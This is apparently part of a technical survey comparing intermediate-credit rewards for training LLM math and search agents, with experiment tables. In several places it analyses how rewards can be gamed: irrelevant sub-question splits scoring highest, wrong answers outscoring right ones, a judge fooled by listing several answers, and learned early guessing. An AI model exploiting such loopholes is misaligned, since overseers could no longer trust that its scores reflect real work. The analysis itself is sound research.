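Whole-rollout credit is barely better than an outcome reward at ten steps. At forty steps, raising the ratio to 1 takes about 7,500 rollouts with an outcome reward, 21 with whole-rollout credit, and one or two with turn-level credit.

Turn-level credit can have a smaller advantage on less regular tasks. In its worst case, many points become reachable together after a long chain of steps, and its ratio also falls as *n*^(−1/2). The model also omits GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. This doesn't change the rates for a chain, but for independent parts, subtracting the mean keeps the ratio for whole-rollout credit roughly constant, so GRPO with whole-rollout credit should do better there than the theorem implies.

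Turn-level credit also has low noise partly because it ignores later consequences. In the theorem, finding the factorisation earns credit for one point but none for the counts it makes possible. Training could therefore favour a step that reaches a point immediately but doesn't help with later steps over one that prepares the full solution. The proof about best policies doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the total reward of a rollout.

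### Tests on longer and longer tasks

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial tasks whose points are easy to check. In Multi-Countdown, the agent solves a series of unrelated number puzzles, such as combining 20, 32, 59 and 75 to make 82. In Matrix Manipulation, it applies a series of operations to a single matrix, such as rotating it or removing a column, so an early mistake makes the later results wrong.

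Turn-level credit outperformed both the outcome reward and whole-rollout credit, and its lead over the outcome reward widened as tasks got longer. The lead widened more slowly on Matrix Manipulation than on Multi-Countdown. The theorem predicts this difference because the matrix operations form a chain, while the number puzzles are independent.

A third task, GSM-Infinite, consists of word problems like the animal puzzle. Here *n* is the length of the shortest path from the given facts to the answer, and 60% of the relationships in each problem are distractions. The rollouts have no natural turns, so Fu and colleagues cut them into four equal-length segments. For each reward, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens. The table shows success rates in percent.

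| Reward | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Process reward | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Point matching, whole rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Point matching, by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the easiest problems, the outcome reward does slightly better than segment credit. At *n* = 16, segment credit leads by 33 points. At *n* = 24, whole-rollout credit no longer helps, and only segment credit raises success well above its level before training, though the agent still fails four times in five.

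The process reward does poorly even at *n* = 8, where its success rate is less than half that of the outcome reward. In this baseline, the judge checked each segment for errors, so valid steps could earn credit even if they made no progress. It also assessed each segment separately, without the definitions from earlier ones, and the reward had no shortcut rule. The judge was also a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A stronger process reward might have narrowed the gap.

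Several other choices were essential at *n* = 24. Fu and colleagues added the outcome reward to every segment's progress reward. Without this addition, success fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, close to the level before training. They attribute the drop to the model needing the outcome reward to learn the answer format and finish within the token limit. Removing it also cut the link between early segments and the final result, which could have contributed.

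They also subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With the division, success was 7.1%, lower than with the outcome reward. Dividing enlarges small differences in progress, as it does with InfoFlow's weighted sum when every rollout fails, and this may have made the judge's errors more harmful. Progressive point matching therefore depends on changes to GRPO as well as on its reward.

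### What the judge can and cannot detect

The judge's prompt matters because a progress score is useful only if a higher score means a better chance of success. Fu and colleagues tested this by giving a policy the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a reference solution, letting it continue, and comparing its success rate with the judge's progress score. The rank correlation was 0.856 with their prompt and 0.768 with an ordinary grading prompt. Ignoring ties, this means that progress and success ranked about 93% of pairs in the same order with their prompt, and about 88% with the ordinary one.

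Every test rollout built on the reference solution or started from nothing, so the result doesn't show how well the judge handles a valid solution by another method, or whether a trained policy can fool it. The prompt asks for a verbatim quotation to support each point, but tells the judge to accept a correct statement even if the reasoning behind it is unsound. It also has no penalty for wrong statements next to the right one, so an agent could earn the point by claiming 50, 51 and 52 solutions for the same line.

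### Competition mathematics

Results on real problems are more mixed. Fu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a large set of mathematics problems. They limited each rollout to about 8,000 tokens in training and about 16,000 in testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, two American competitions. Verifree, one of the baselines, rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable, without splitting that solution into points.

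| Reward | AIME, one attempt | AIME, eight attempts | HMMT, one attempt | HMMT, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0 | 74.0 | 34.6 | 56.9 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 56.0 | 72.7 | 35.4 | 55.6 |
| Process reward | 54.2 | 75.6 | 36.7 | 53.7 |
| Verifree | 56.9 | 75.7 | 35.8 | 57.8 |
| Progressive point matching | 53.5 | 74.8 | 37.9 | 59.8 |

With one attempt per problem, progressive point matching scores 2.5 points below the outcome reward on AIME and 2.5 points above it on HMMT. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. With eight attempts, progressive point matching scores higher on both. Verifree, which also learns from the reference solutions, does better than progressive point matching on AIME and worse on HMMT. These scores don't show a clear benefit from dividing the solution into points.

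The original model already solves about half the AIME problems, so an outcome reward gives it plenty of successes to learn from. Partial credit should matter more on problems the model almost never solves. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests this on 1,758 problems that a model solved in at most three of eight attempts. Rewarding correct answers and giving credit for individual steps produced the highest accuracy, 52.1%, on the hardest test problems. A reward based on a judge's score without the answer key did worse than one based on the answer key alone. There were only 134 of these hardest problems, but the result fits the GSM-Infinite finding that partial credit works better alongside an outcome reward than instead of it.

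For a more extreme test, Fu and colleagues used problems from a collection in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026). When Qu and colleagues mixed easier problems into training to help a model with hard ones, the model improved mainly on the easy problems and progressed more slowly on the hard ones. Their method, POPE, instead gives the model the beginning of a correct solution in some rollouts. The model learns to finish from there, and some of what it learns carries over when it attempts the same problems without help.

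Fu and colleagues selected 382 problems that a small model never solved in 16 attempts but solved at least once when given ten paragraphs of a solution. About 0.2% of rollouts provided a training signal with an outcome reward, compared with about 95% with progressive point matching. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, after training with a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000.

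| Reward | Trained at 4,000: one attempt | Eight attempts | Trained at 8,000: one attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| POPE | 1.2 | 6.3 | – | – |
| Point matching, no shortcut rule | 2.1 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 11.7 |
| Point matching | 3.5 | 14.8 | 3.9 | 12.5 |

The model trained with the outcome reward did no better than the untrained model. After training with 4,000 tokens, progressive point matching solved about 57 of the 382 problems (14.8%) within eight attempts, compared with about 24 for POPE. The scores appear to come from the training problems, so they show that the agent could learn from problems it had never solved, but not how well it would do on new ones.

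The comparison may also understate what POPE can do. Fu and colleagues gave it only one paragraph of each solution, although they had chosen problems for which ten paragraphs were enough to produce a success. Qu and colleagues designed POPE for much longer rollouts and, in their own set-up, used it to raise a model's score on a competition benchmark from 48% to 58%.

The shortcut rule helped after training with 4,000 tokens but made little difference at 8,000. The agent rarely reached the goal on these problems, so it had few chances to earn full credit for an unexpected route. In theory, the rule matters most when a problem can be solved in several ways, which this experiment hardly tested.

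### Token limits and early guesses

The agent trained with 8,000 tokens did slightly better than the one trained with 4,000 when each had one attempt per problem. With eight attempts it did worse, even though it had more room to work. Fu and colleagues found that its answers had become much shorter, because it tended to guess early and stop reasoning.

They suggest the effect depends on how the token limit compares with solution length. The agent has room to finish its work under a generous limit, but under a moderate one it can sometimes succeed by hurrying, and training reinforces this habit. At 4,000 tokens, the original model never solved these problems, so almost all of the reward came from intermediate points and the agent had little incentive to rush to an answer.

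Clay and colleagues had a related concern that equal credit for every step may lead an agent to settle for the reward from a few early milestones. They therefore gave later milestones more weight, from 0.05 for each of the first two to 0.25 for the last. Progressive point matching gives every point the same weight, so although continuing never reduces an agent's progress, the step to the right answer may add only a tenth of the total.

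Outcome rewards, like partial credit, can lead to short answers. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an outcome reward and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model was 34.8 points more accurate than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when both had 64,000. It had learned to stop after about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original used about 27,000. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a similar change with a limit of 256 tokens. The model learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning, which worked on familiar problems but less well on unfamiliar ones.

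Fu and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by leaving out rollouts that hit the token limit, so that training would not penalise long reasoning directly. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this remedy with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and it helped only a little. At 64,000 tokens, the trained model was still 19.1 points behind the original, compared with 22.3 points without the remedy. This is probably because all the successes the model can learn from are still short.

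The proof's condition fails in practice for the agent trained with 4,000 tokens, because the policy has almost no chance of success within that limit. Its reward therefore favoured progress over finishing, which helped once the agent had 16,000 tokens to complete the work. If the limit had stayed at 4,000, the training would have achieved very little, because the agent solved only 0.5% of the problems in one attempt at that length.

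## Rewarding the way a question is split in SubSearch

*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) rewards a search agent for splitting a question well. A formula scores the split from the wording of the question, the sub-questions and the search results, so training doesn't require a list of the right intermediate results for every task. InfoFlow, MiRA and progressive point matching all require such a list.

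The agent has 3 billion parameters and trains with GRPO in groups of five rollouts. Its training questions come from Natural Questions, where most questions are about single facts, and HotpotQA, where answers need facts from several articles. The prompt lets the agent split a question into up to three sub-questions and search for them at the same time. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether China CITIC Bank or UniCredit has more branches, and a sensible split has one sub-question for each bank's number of branches.

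### Three similarity scores

The scores rely on an embedding model, φ, which turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts, written sim, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Below, *x* is the original question and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the sub-questions.

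Answerability measures how closely the search results match a sub-question. It is the average similarity between the sub-question and the top *k* documents, with *k* = 3:

$$R_{\text{answerability}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{sim}\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(d_{i,j})\big)$$

Suppose the three documents for the CITIC sub-question have similarities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 (all similarities here are invented). The sub-question's answerability is then 0.80. If the UniCredit documents have similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, that sub-question's answerability is 0.70, and the average of the two is 0.75.

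Coverage measures whether the sub-questions together keep the meaning of the original. It compares the question with the average of the sub-question vectors:

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \text{sim}\Big(\phi(x),\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\Big)$$

If two sub-questions each have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.6 to each other, and every vector has length 1, the average of the two sub-question vectors has length √((1 + 0.6)/2), or 0.894. Coverage is then 0.8 / 0.894, or about 0.89.

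Splitability is meant to stop the agent from asking the same thing twice. It multiplies each sub-question's similarity to the original by one minus its average similarity to the other sub-questions:

$$r_{\text{split}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}\big(\phi(x),\phi(x_i)\big)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{sim}\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

Each bank sub-question gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.6), so splitability is 0.32. The decomposition score weights coverage and splitability equally, so it is about 0.61. Averaging this with the answerability of 0.75 gives an intermediate score of 0.68.

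### High scores for a useless split

None of these scores depends on whether the sub-questions help answer the question. The table compares the sensible split with two useless ones. One rewords the whole question twice, and the other asks where CITIC has its head office and who founded UniCredit. The last column assumes an answerability of 0.75 for all three splits.

| Split | Similarity to question | Similarity to each other | Coverage | Splitability | Intermediate score |
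|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches of each bank | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Whole question, reworded | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Head office and founder | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The reworded questions score almost nothing on splitability, but their high coverage makes up for much of that. The irrelevant questions score highest because they differ more from each other, which raises both coverage and splitability. When a question compares two subjects, the best sub-questions usually ask the same thing about each, so they are fairly similar and the formula gives them a lower score.

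If three rollouts with these splits all gave wrong answers, their GRPO advantages would be about 0.13, −1.28 and 1.16, so training would favour the irrelevant questions most.

Two of the paper's sample rollouts show that a poor search can resemble the question. One question asks for the death date of the man who shot Chris Stockley of the band The Dingoes. The agent first searches for when Stockley himself died, a query that shares most of its words with the question and returns articles about the band. Petcu and colleagues call this search useless, although the agent later answers correctly.

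The other rollout fails. The agent has to find the theatre where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. Its first search identifies the composer as Andrew Lippa, but it then searches for nearly the same words without adding his name. It gets more pages about the musical and answers with the Broadway theatre where the show opened. Those pages are probably very similar to the query, so answerability would be high even though the search had no chance of finding the answer.

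The formulas also leave out the case where the agent doesn't split the question. With only one sub-question, *n* − 1 is zero and splitability is undefined. If the system counts the decomposition score as zero in that case, the agent can earn a higher reward by splitting a question that needs only one search.

### Paying only for failures

Petcu and colleagues first combined the answer and the intermediate score *q* in a weighted sum. They then changed to a residual rule, which pays for the intermediate score only when the answer is wrong. If *r*_answer is the outcome reward, the two rules are

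$$r_{\text{weighted}} = a\,r_{\text{answer}} + b\,q, \qquad r_{\text{residual}} = r_{\text{answer}} + b\,(1 - r_{\text{answer}})\,q$$

SubSearch replaced the weighted sum with the residual rule because the sum penalised rollouts that reached the right answer through imperfect sub-questions. Under the residual rule, every correct answer earns a reward of 1, however the agent split the question. Zhao, Li and colleagues' reward for entity names also avoids this penalty.

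With the weighted sum, a wrong answer can also earn more than a correct one if *b* is larger than *a*. At *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7, a wrong answer with an intermediate score of 0.9 earns 0.63, while a correct answer with a score of 0.4 earns 0.58. With the residual rule and *b* = 1, the wrong answer with the irrelevant split earns 0.71 and any correct answer earns 1. That wrong answer could earn more than a correct one only if *b* were above 1.4.

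A separate format reward narrows this margin. It adds at most 0.2 when the agent's output has the required structure and passes a retrieval check. A well-formatted wrong answer with an intermediate score of 0.85 would earn 1.05 at *b* = 1, slightly more than a correct answer that earned no format reward.

As with InfoFlow, a less successful policy can still have the higher average reward. At *b* = 1, a policy that answers 40% of questions correctly and scores 0.63 on its failures averages 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.63, or 0.778. One that answers only 25% correctly but scores 0.71 on its failures averages 0.783. A small improvement in similarity scores can offset a large loss of accuracy because most failures receive well over half the reward of a success.

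During training, the final version raises *b* when recent answers have mostly been wrong and lowers it as the agent improves. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers that Petcu and colleagues measured after 400 training steps.

| Reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| Answerability | 42.0 | 35.6 |
| Splitability | 40.9 | 34.5 |
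| Combined, weighted sum | 39.4 | 26.9 |
| Combined, residual rule | 40.8 | 28.2 |
| Combined, residual rule with varying *b* | 42.5 | 35.1 |

On HotpotQA, the residual rule alone gained only 1.3 points over the weighted sum and still did worse than rewarding correct answers. Varying *b* added another 6.9 points, which is surprisingly large because *b*, like InfoFlow's *w*, cancels under GRPO when all the rollouts in a group fail with the same format reward. Varying *b* can then affect training only through groups that contain a success. Petcu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

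### Results against a stronger baseline

Petcu and colleagues mainly compare SubSearch with Search-R1, an earlier agent that learns from an outcome reward. They also trained a version that had the prompt about splitting questions but no reward for doing it. All these agents started from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

The Search-R1 scores are identical to the outcome-only scores in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). That study also tested a format reward with the same model and training method, and the last row of the table shows the result. The final column averages seven benchmarks.

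| Agent | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, outcome reward only | 42.1 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 31.2 |
| Splitting by prompt alone | 40.1 | 30.2 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| SubSearch | 46.3 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 42.9 | 37.2 | 30.7 | 38.2 |

The prompt alone barely changed the HotpotQA score, and SubSearch improved on it by 6.0 points. Its 10.7-point gain on Bamboogle, a small benchmark, is about two standard errors.

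But SubSearch also includes a format reward, and Jin and colleagues got a higher average by adding just a format reward to Search-R1. Much of SubSearch's advantage over the outcome-only baseline may therefore come from teaching a base model to call the search engine properly. A fair test of the split scores would compare SubSearch with an agent that had the same prompt and format reward.

SubSearch's paper doesn't define its retrieval check, but Jin and colleagues use a similar symbol for whether a retrieved passage contains the correct answer. If SubSearch uses that definition, part of its format reward depends on finding the answer.

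The method did worse with an instruct model, which has had extra training to follow instructions. Training tended to collapse early, so Petcu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps instead of 600. The agent scored below the instruct version of Search-R1 on all seven benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where it scored 30.0% against 33.1%. Jin and colleagues also found that a format reward lowered the average score of the 3-billion-parameter instruct model under GRPO, from 33.6% to 31.9%.

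### The conflict over Natural Questions

According to SubSearch's ablation, intermediate rewards harm performance on Natural Questions, where few questions need splitting. Yet in the main results, SubSearch scores 46.3% on the same benchmark, up from 40.1% with the prompt alone.

The two comparisons use different baselines. The ablation's answer-only agent scored 44.3% after 400 steps, above the 40.1% for the prompt-only agent and the 42.1% for Search-R1. SubSearch's final reward gave 42.5% at step 400, but the agent in the main results trained for 600 steps. The main results don't include the ablation's answer-only agent after 600 steps, so the 6.2-point gain could come partly from longer training or a weak baseline.

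The evidence for HotpotQA is more consistent. All three outcome-only scores lie between 29.7% and 30.5%, and the agent trained with the final reward was already 4.6 points ahead of the answer-only agent at step 400.

### Comparing the split with a reference plan

A reward can measure the relevance of a split more directly by comparing it with a good one. In *GlobalRAG*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one plan for each training question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o then answered correctly. Each plan is a graph whose nodes are sub-questions and whose arrows show which sub-questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

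One of the paper's questions is what the river fed by Toongabbie Creek flows into. A natural plan is to identify the river (the Parramatta) and then find what it flows into (Sydney Harbour). The graph of this plan has two nodes and one arrow.

The agent's plan earns a structure score for having the same shape as the reference. If *d* is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, and the reference has *N* nodes and *E* arrows, the score is

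$$R_{\text{structure}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{d}{N + E}\Big)$$

A plan that doesn't split the river question is missing one node and one arrow, so it still scores exp(−2/3), or 0.51. Any two-step chain scores 1, even if its sub-questions are irrelevant. A meaning score corrects for this by adding up the cosine similarities of matching sub-questions and dividing by the number of sub-questions in the reference plan.

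The agent also earns a completion score, which compares its answers to the sub-questions with GPT-4o's. This score rewards named sub-goals, much as InfoFlow does. Each of the three scores has a weight of 0.5, and a valid format earns 0.1. These rewards fade out during training, while a correct final answer always earns 1.

At the start of training, a wrong answer can therefore outscore a right one. An agent might write a perfectly shaped plan with a meaning score of 0.9, find the Parramatta, and wrongly give it as the final answer. It would score about 1.3, while an agent that correctly answers "Sydney Harbour" without a readable plan would score 1.

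The table below gives the ablation's average scores on five benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter instruct model. The last row is Search-R1 trained on the same questions.

| Version | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full GlobalRAG | 27.3 |
| No structure score | 26.0 |
| No meaning score | 25.2 |
| No completion score | 23.2 |
| Search-R1, same questions | 23.5 |

Without the completion score, GlobalRAG does no better than Search-R1, even with both planning rewards. On these figures, rewarding a good plan helps only if the agent is also rewarded for answering the sub-questions correctly. The full system beat Search-R1 by 5.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 2.7 points with Llama 3.1.

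Luo, Cheng and colleagues also found that doubling the weight on the two planning scores made training unstable towards the end, with sudden drops in accuracy. The rewards also slow training. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took 685 seconds instead of 369, partly because calculating the rewards took 112 seconds instead of one.

Scoring agents against a single reference plan could penalise them for finding other good plans. To check this, SubSearch sampled five answers to each Bamboogle question from the trained agent. The 254 correct answers used 144 different plans, so the agent doesn't just repeat one plan per question, though some of these plans may differ only in wording.

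### Rewarding the act of splitting

*ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler signal. HotpotQA labels each question as a comparison, like the one about the two banks, or as a bridge question, where the agent needs one answer before it can look for the next. The agent earns a decomposition reward for splitting comparisons and for leaving other questions whole. The reward for splitting is larger because comparisons are rarer in the training data.

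Under a search-count reward, the agent loses 0.35 on a comparison question for every search after the first, and a split query counts as one search. On a bridge question, it loses 0.35 if it searches only once.

Under these rules, the bonus doesn't depend on the content of the sub-questions, so two rewordings of the bank question would earn the same bonus as the sensible split. The rules can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. An agent that answers the bank question correctly after four successive searches gets 1 − 3 × 0.35, or −0.05, while one that splits the question, searches once and gives the wrong answer gets more than 0.15.

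ParallelSearch nevertheless averaged 45.8% over seven benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter base model, compared with 43.4% for Search-R1. It also needed fewer turns on comparison questions. But splitting more questions did not always lead to more correct answers. On comparison questions from MultihopRAG, a benchmark not used in training, ParallelSearch split 61% of questions and answered 57.3% correctly. Search-R1, given a prompt about splitting, split 20% and answered 59.8% correctly.

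The ablation varied the weight on the decomposition reward while keeping the search-count penalty at 0.35. It used only comparison questions from the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmarks.

| Decomposition weight | HotpotQA: questions split (%) | HotpotQA: correct (%) | 2Wiki: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 63.6 | 61.0 |
| 0.15 | 94.3 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| 0.35 | 91.0 | 62.0 | 59.9 |
| 0.50 | 95.6 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

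The agent split more than 90% of the HotpotQA comparisons even with no decomposition reward, so the prompt and the search-count penalty were enough to produce this behavior. A decomposition weight of 0.15 gave the best accuracy, but 0.35 was worse than 0 on both benchmarks. This uneven pattern suggests that chance played a large part. In a second test, removing the search-count penalty lowered accuracy to 61.0% and 60.5% and raised the number of turns. The row for a penalty of 0.50 in this test has the same six figures as the row for a decomposition weight of 0.50, which looks like a copying error.

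### Whether rewards for retrieval help at all

If a good split is meant to find the right documents, a designer could reward finding them directly. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a reward of 0.1 when its final answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the correct one. Like SubSearch's residual rule, this reward applies only to failures. They trained base models of two sizes with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that uses a value function. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks.

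| Model and method | No retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The reward lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, and larger retrieval rewards made the results worse. Jin and colleagues argue that the outcome reward already teaches an agent to search well, because the agent usually has to find the answer before giving it.

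The test is narrow, however. The agent gets no reward for finding an intermediate result such as the Parramatta River, which is where partial credit should help most. On comparison questions, the reward is very easy to earn. The answer to the bank question is "UniCredit", and nearly any search about the two banks will return a passage containing that name.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with a 4-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 questions from Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each sub-question. The agent earned credit for the share of sub-questions whose passages it had retrieved. Adding this credit to the rollout's total reward raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.6, and giving it only to the search that found the passages raised the score to 54.3. The score gives partial marks for overlapping words.

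The standard error of the difference is at most about 1.25 points if the agents answered separate samples of the 3,197 test questions. The 1.4-point gain could therefore be due to chance, while the 3.1-point gain is less likely to be. Both gains may be slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues used the same benchmarks to make design decisions.

Rewarding every sub-question doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Jin and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues also saw a gain from rewarding retrieval of the final answer. Adding this to the total reward raised the average on the six larger benchmarks by about 1.4 points. The two studies also used different models and training questions, and Huang and colleagues gave the bonus after correct answers as well as wrong ones.

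Missing documents may also distort comparisons like these. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search agents use, including GlobalRAG, ParallelSearch and those of Jin and colleagues. It lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. It also failed at least once on 866 of those 1,697, so the outcome reward reinforced whatever searches the correct rollouts had made.

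Adding the missing documents before training raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did. Zhao, Ding and colleagues then compared an outcome reward with three ways of giving credit to individual steps. The outcome reward had the best average in three of five set-ups. One of the alternatives rewards each search for raising the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, it came within half a point of the outcome reward. With an older base model, it scored 29.7% against the outcome reward's 45.5%, probably because that model's estimates were too poor to guide the search.

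## Credit only for sub-goals backed by cited evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a citation-aware rubric reward meant to favour researched answers over lucky guesses. A sub-goal counts only if the agent's final response names what it found, cites pages that support it and connects it to the answer. This is stricter than checking only whether the agent retrieved the right page or named the right person, since an agent can retrieve a page without using it or name a person without finding a page. Wrong answers earn nothing, so the reward can't help with questions that the agent never solves.

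### Five checks for one question

Before training, a language model splits each question into single-step statements, which Zhang and colleagues call rubrics. Placeholders stand for the entities that the agent has to find. The model sees only the question and has instructions not to guess the entities, so the method doesn't need a list of intermediate answers. The Collins question might become five checks:

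1. E0 is a literary genre known as the "novel-with-a-secret".
2. E1 defined E0.
3. Charles Dickens was a mentor to E1.
4. E1 wrote E2.
5. E2 draws on legends about the Hope Diamond.

E0 is the answer. Dickens has no placeholder because the question already names him, so copying out his name earns nothing.

After each rollout, a second language model judges the final response. It replaces each placeholder with the name the agent gave, and a check fails if any of its names is missing. The judge then reads the text the agent saw from up to 20 cited pages and decides whether that text fully supports each completed statement.

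The last step keeps only the supported checks that connect to the answer, either directly or through other supported checks. Suppose the agent cites a page about Dickens mentoring Collins, but no page showing that Collins defined the sensation novel. Then check 3 doesn't count, because nothing connects Collins to the answer. Without this rule, an agent could pass checks 4 and 5 with any book about the Hope Diamond.

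The rubric score *q* is the share of checks that pass all these tests. If *r*ᵢ is the outcome reward of rollout *i*, its total reward is

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\,r_i\,\frac{q_i}{\max_j q_j}$$

Zhang and colleagues set the shaping weight α to 0.3, so a correct answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for evidence. A wrong answer earns 0. Dividing each evidence score by the highest in the group helps when a question contains a mistake. For example, one question wrongly calls the racehorse Sing Sing the offspring of Owen Tudor. No accurate page could support that claim, but the best-supported correct answer could still earn 1.

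A policy with success rate *p* has an average reward between 0.7*p* and *p*. The policy with the highest average reward therefore has at least 70% of the best possible success rate. If the most successful policy answers 30% of questions correctly, the one with the highest average reward answers at least 21% correctly. The corresponding guarantee for InfoFlow's weighted sum was only 9%.

### Scoring a guess under two rules

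The entity-matching reward that Zhao, Li and colleagues developed at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab gives partial credit to failures instead. If *m*ᵢ is the number of known entities that rollout *i* names in its reasoning, the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha\, m_i / \max_j m_j & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weight is again 0.3.

Suppose an agent working on the Collins question guesses "Wilkie Collins" from memory. The known entities are Collins and *The Moonstone*. The table shows the scores for three versions of this rollout. The fourth rollout in the group names both entities and cites pages for all five checks.

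| Rollout | Entity matching: reward | Advantage | Citation checks: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses Collins, answers "detective novel" | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.65 |
| Guesses Collins, answers "sensation novel", cites nothing | 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Same, but cites pages for checks 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Cites pages for all five checks | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.03 |

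With entity matching, training reinforces the guessed answer as strongly as the researched one. With citation checks, the guess's advantage is less than a quarter of the researched answer's, but it is positive, so training still makes guessing more likely in this group. In a group where every answer is correct, an uncited guess would have a negative advantage.

Entity matching and the citation reward differ most when every rollout fails. If three rollouts name no entity and one guesses Collins, entity matching reinforces the guess as strongly as it would a single correct answer. The citation reward gives all four 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

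Under the citation rule, an agent can still start from a guess. If it guesses Collins and then finds pages that confirm every check, it earns full credit.

### How strongly evidence predicts success

Correct rollouts usually name more of the known entities than failed rollouts do, but evidence for how the entities are related seems to be a much better sign of success. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped rollouts by what their cited pages supported. Accuracy was 18.0% with no relevant evidence, 30.8% with evidence for an entity only, and 69.1% with evidence for a relation between entities.

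Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, ran an agent eight times on each of 320 questions. The median correct rollout found 42% of the listed evidence, compared with 26% for the median failed rollout. This comparison pools different questions, so part of the gap may arise because evidence is easier to find on easy questions. The agent also often answered correctly after finding less than half of the evidence.

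Good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 100 rollouts in which how well the agent organised its evidence didn't match whether its answer was correct. In some, a coherent chain of evidence led to the wrong target, while in a few the agent reached the right answer from prior knowledge.

### Gains with short and long contexts

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 synthetic questions, after both had learned from 832 example rollouts. Training rollouts were limited to 64,000 tokens, but the tests also allowed 128,000. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

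| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example rollouts only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Entity matching | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| Citation checks | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, citation checks raised the average by 8.0 and 6.0 points over the outcome reward. On BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, the larger model's score rose from 18.9% to 24.8%, a gain of more than three standard errors. The smaller model gained 2.8 points, just under two standard errors.

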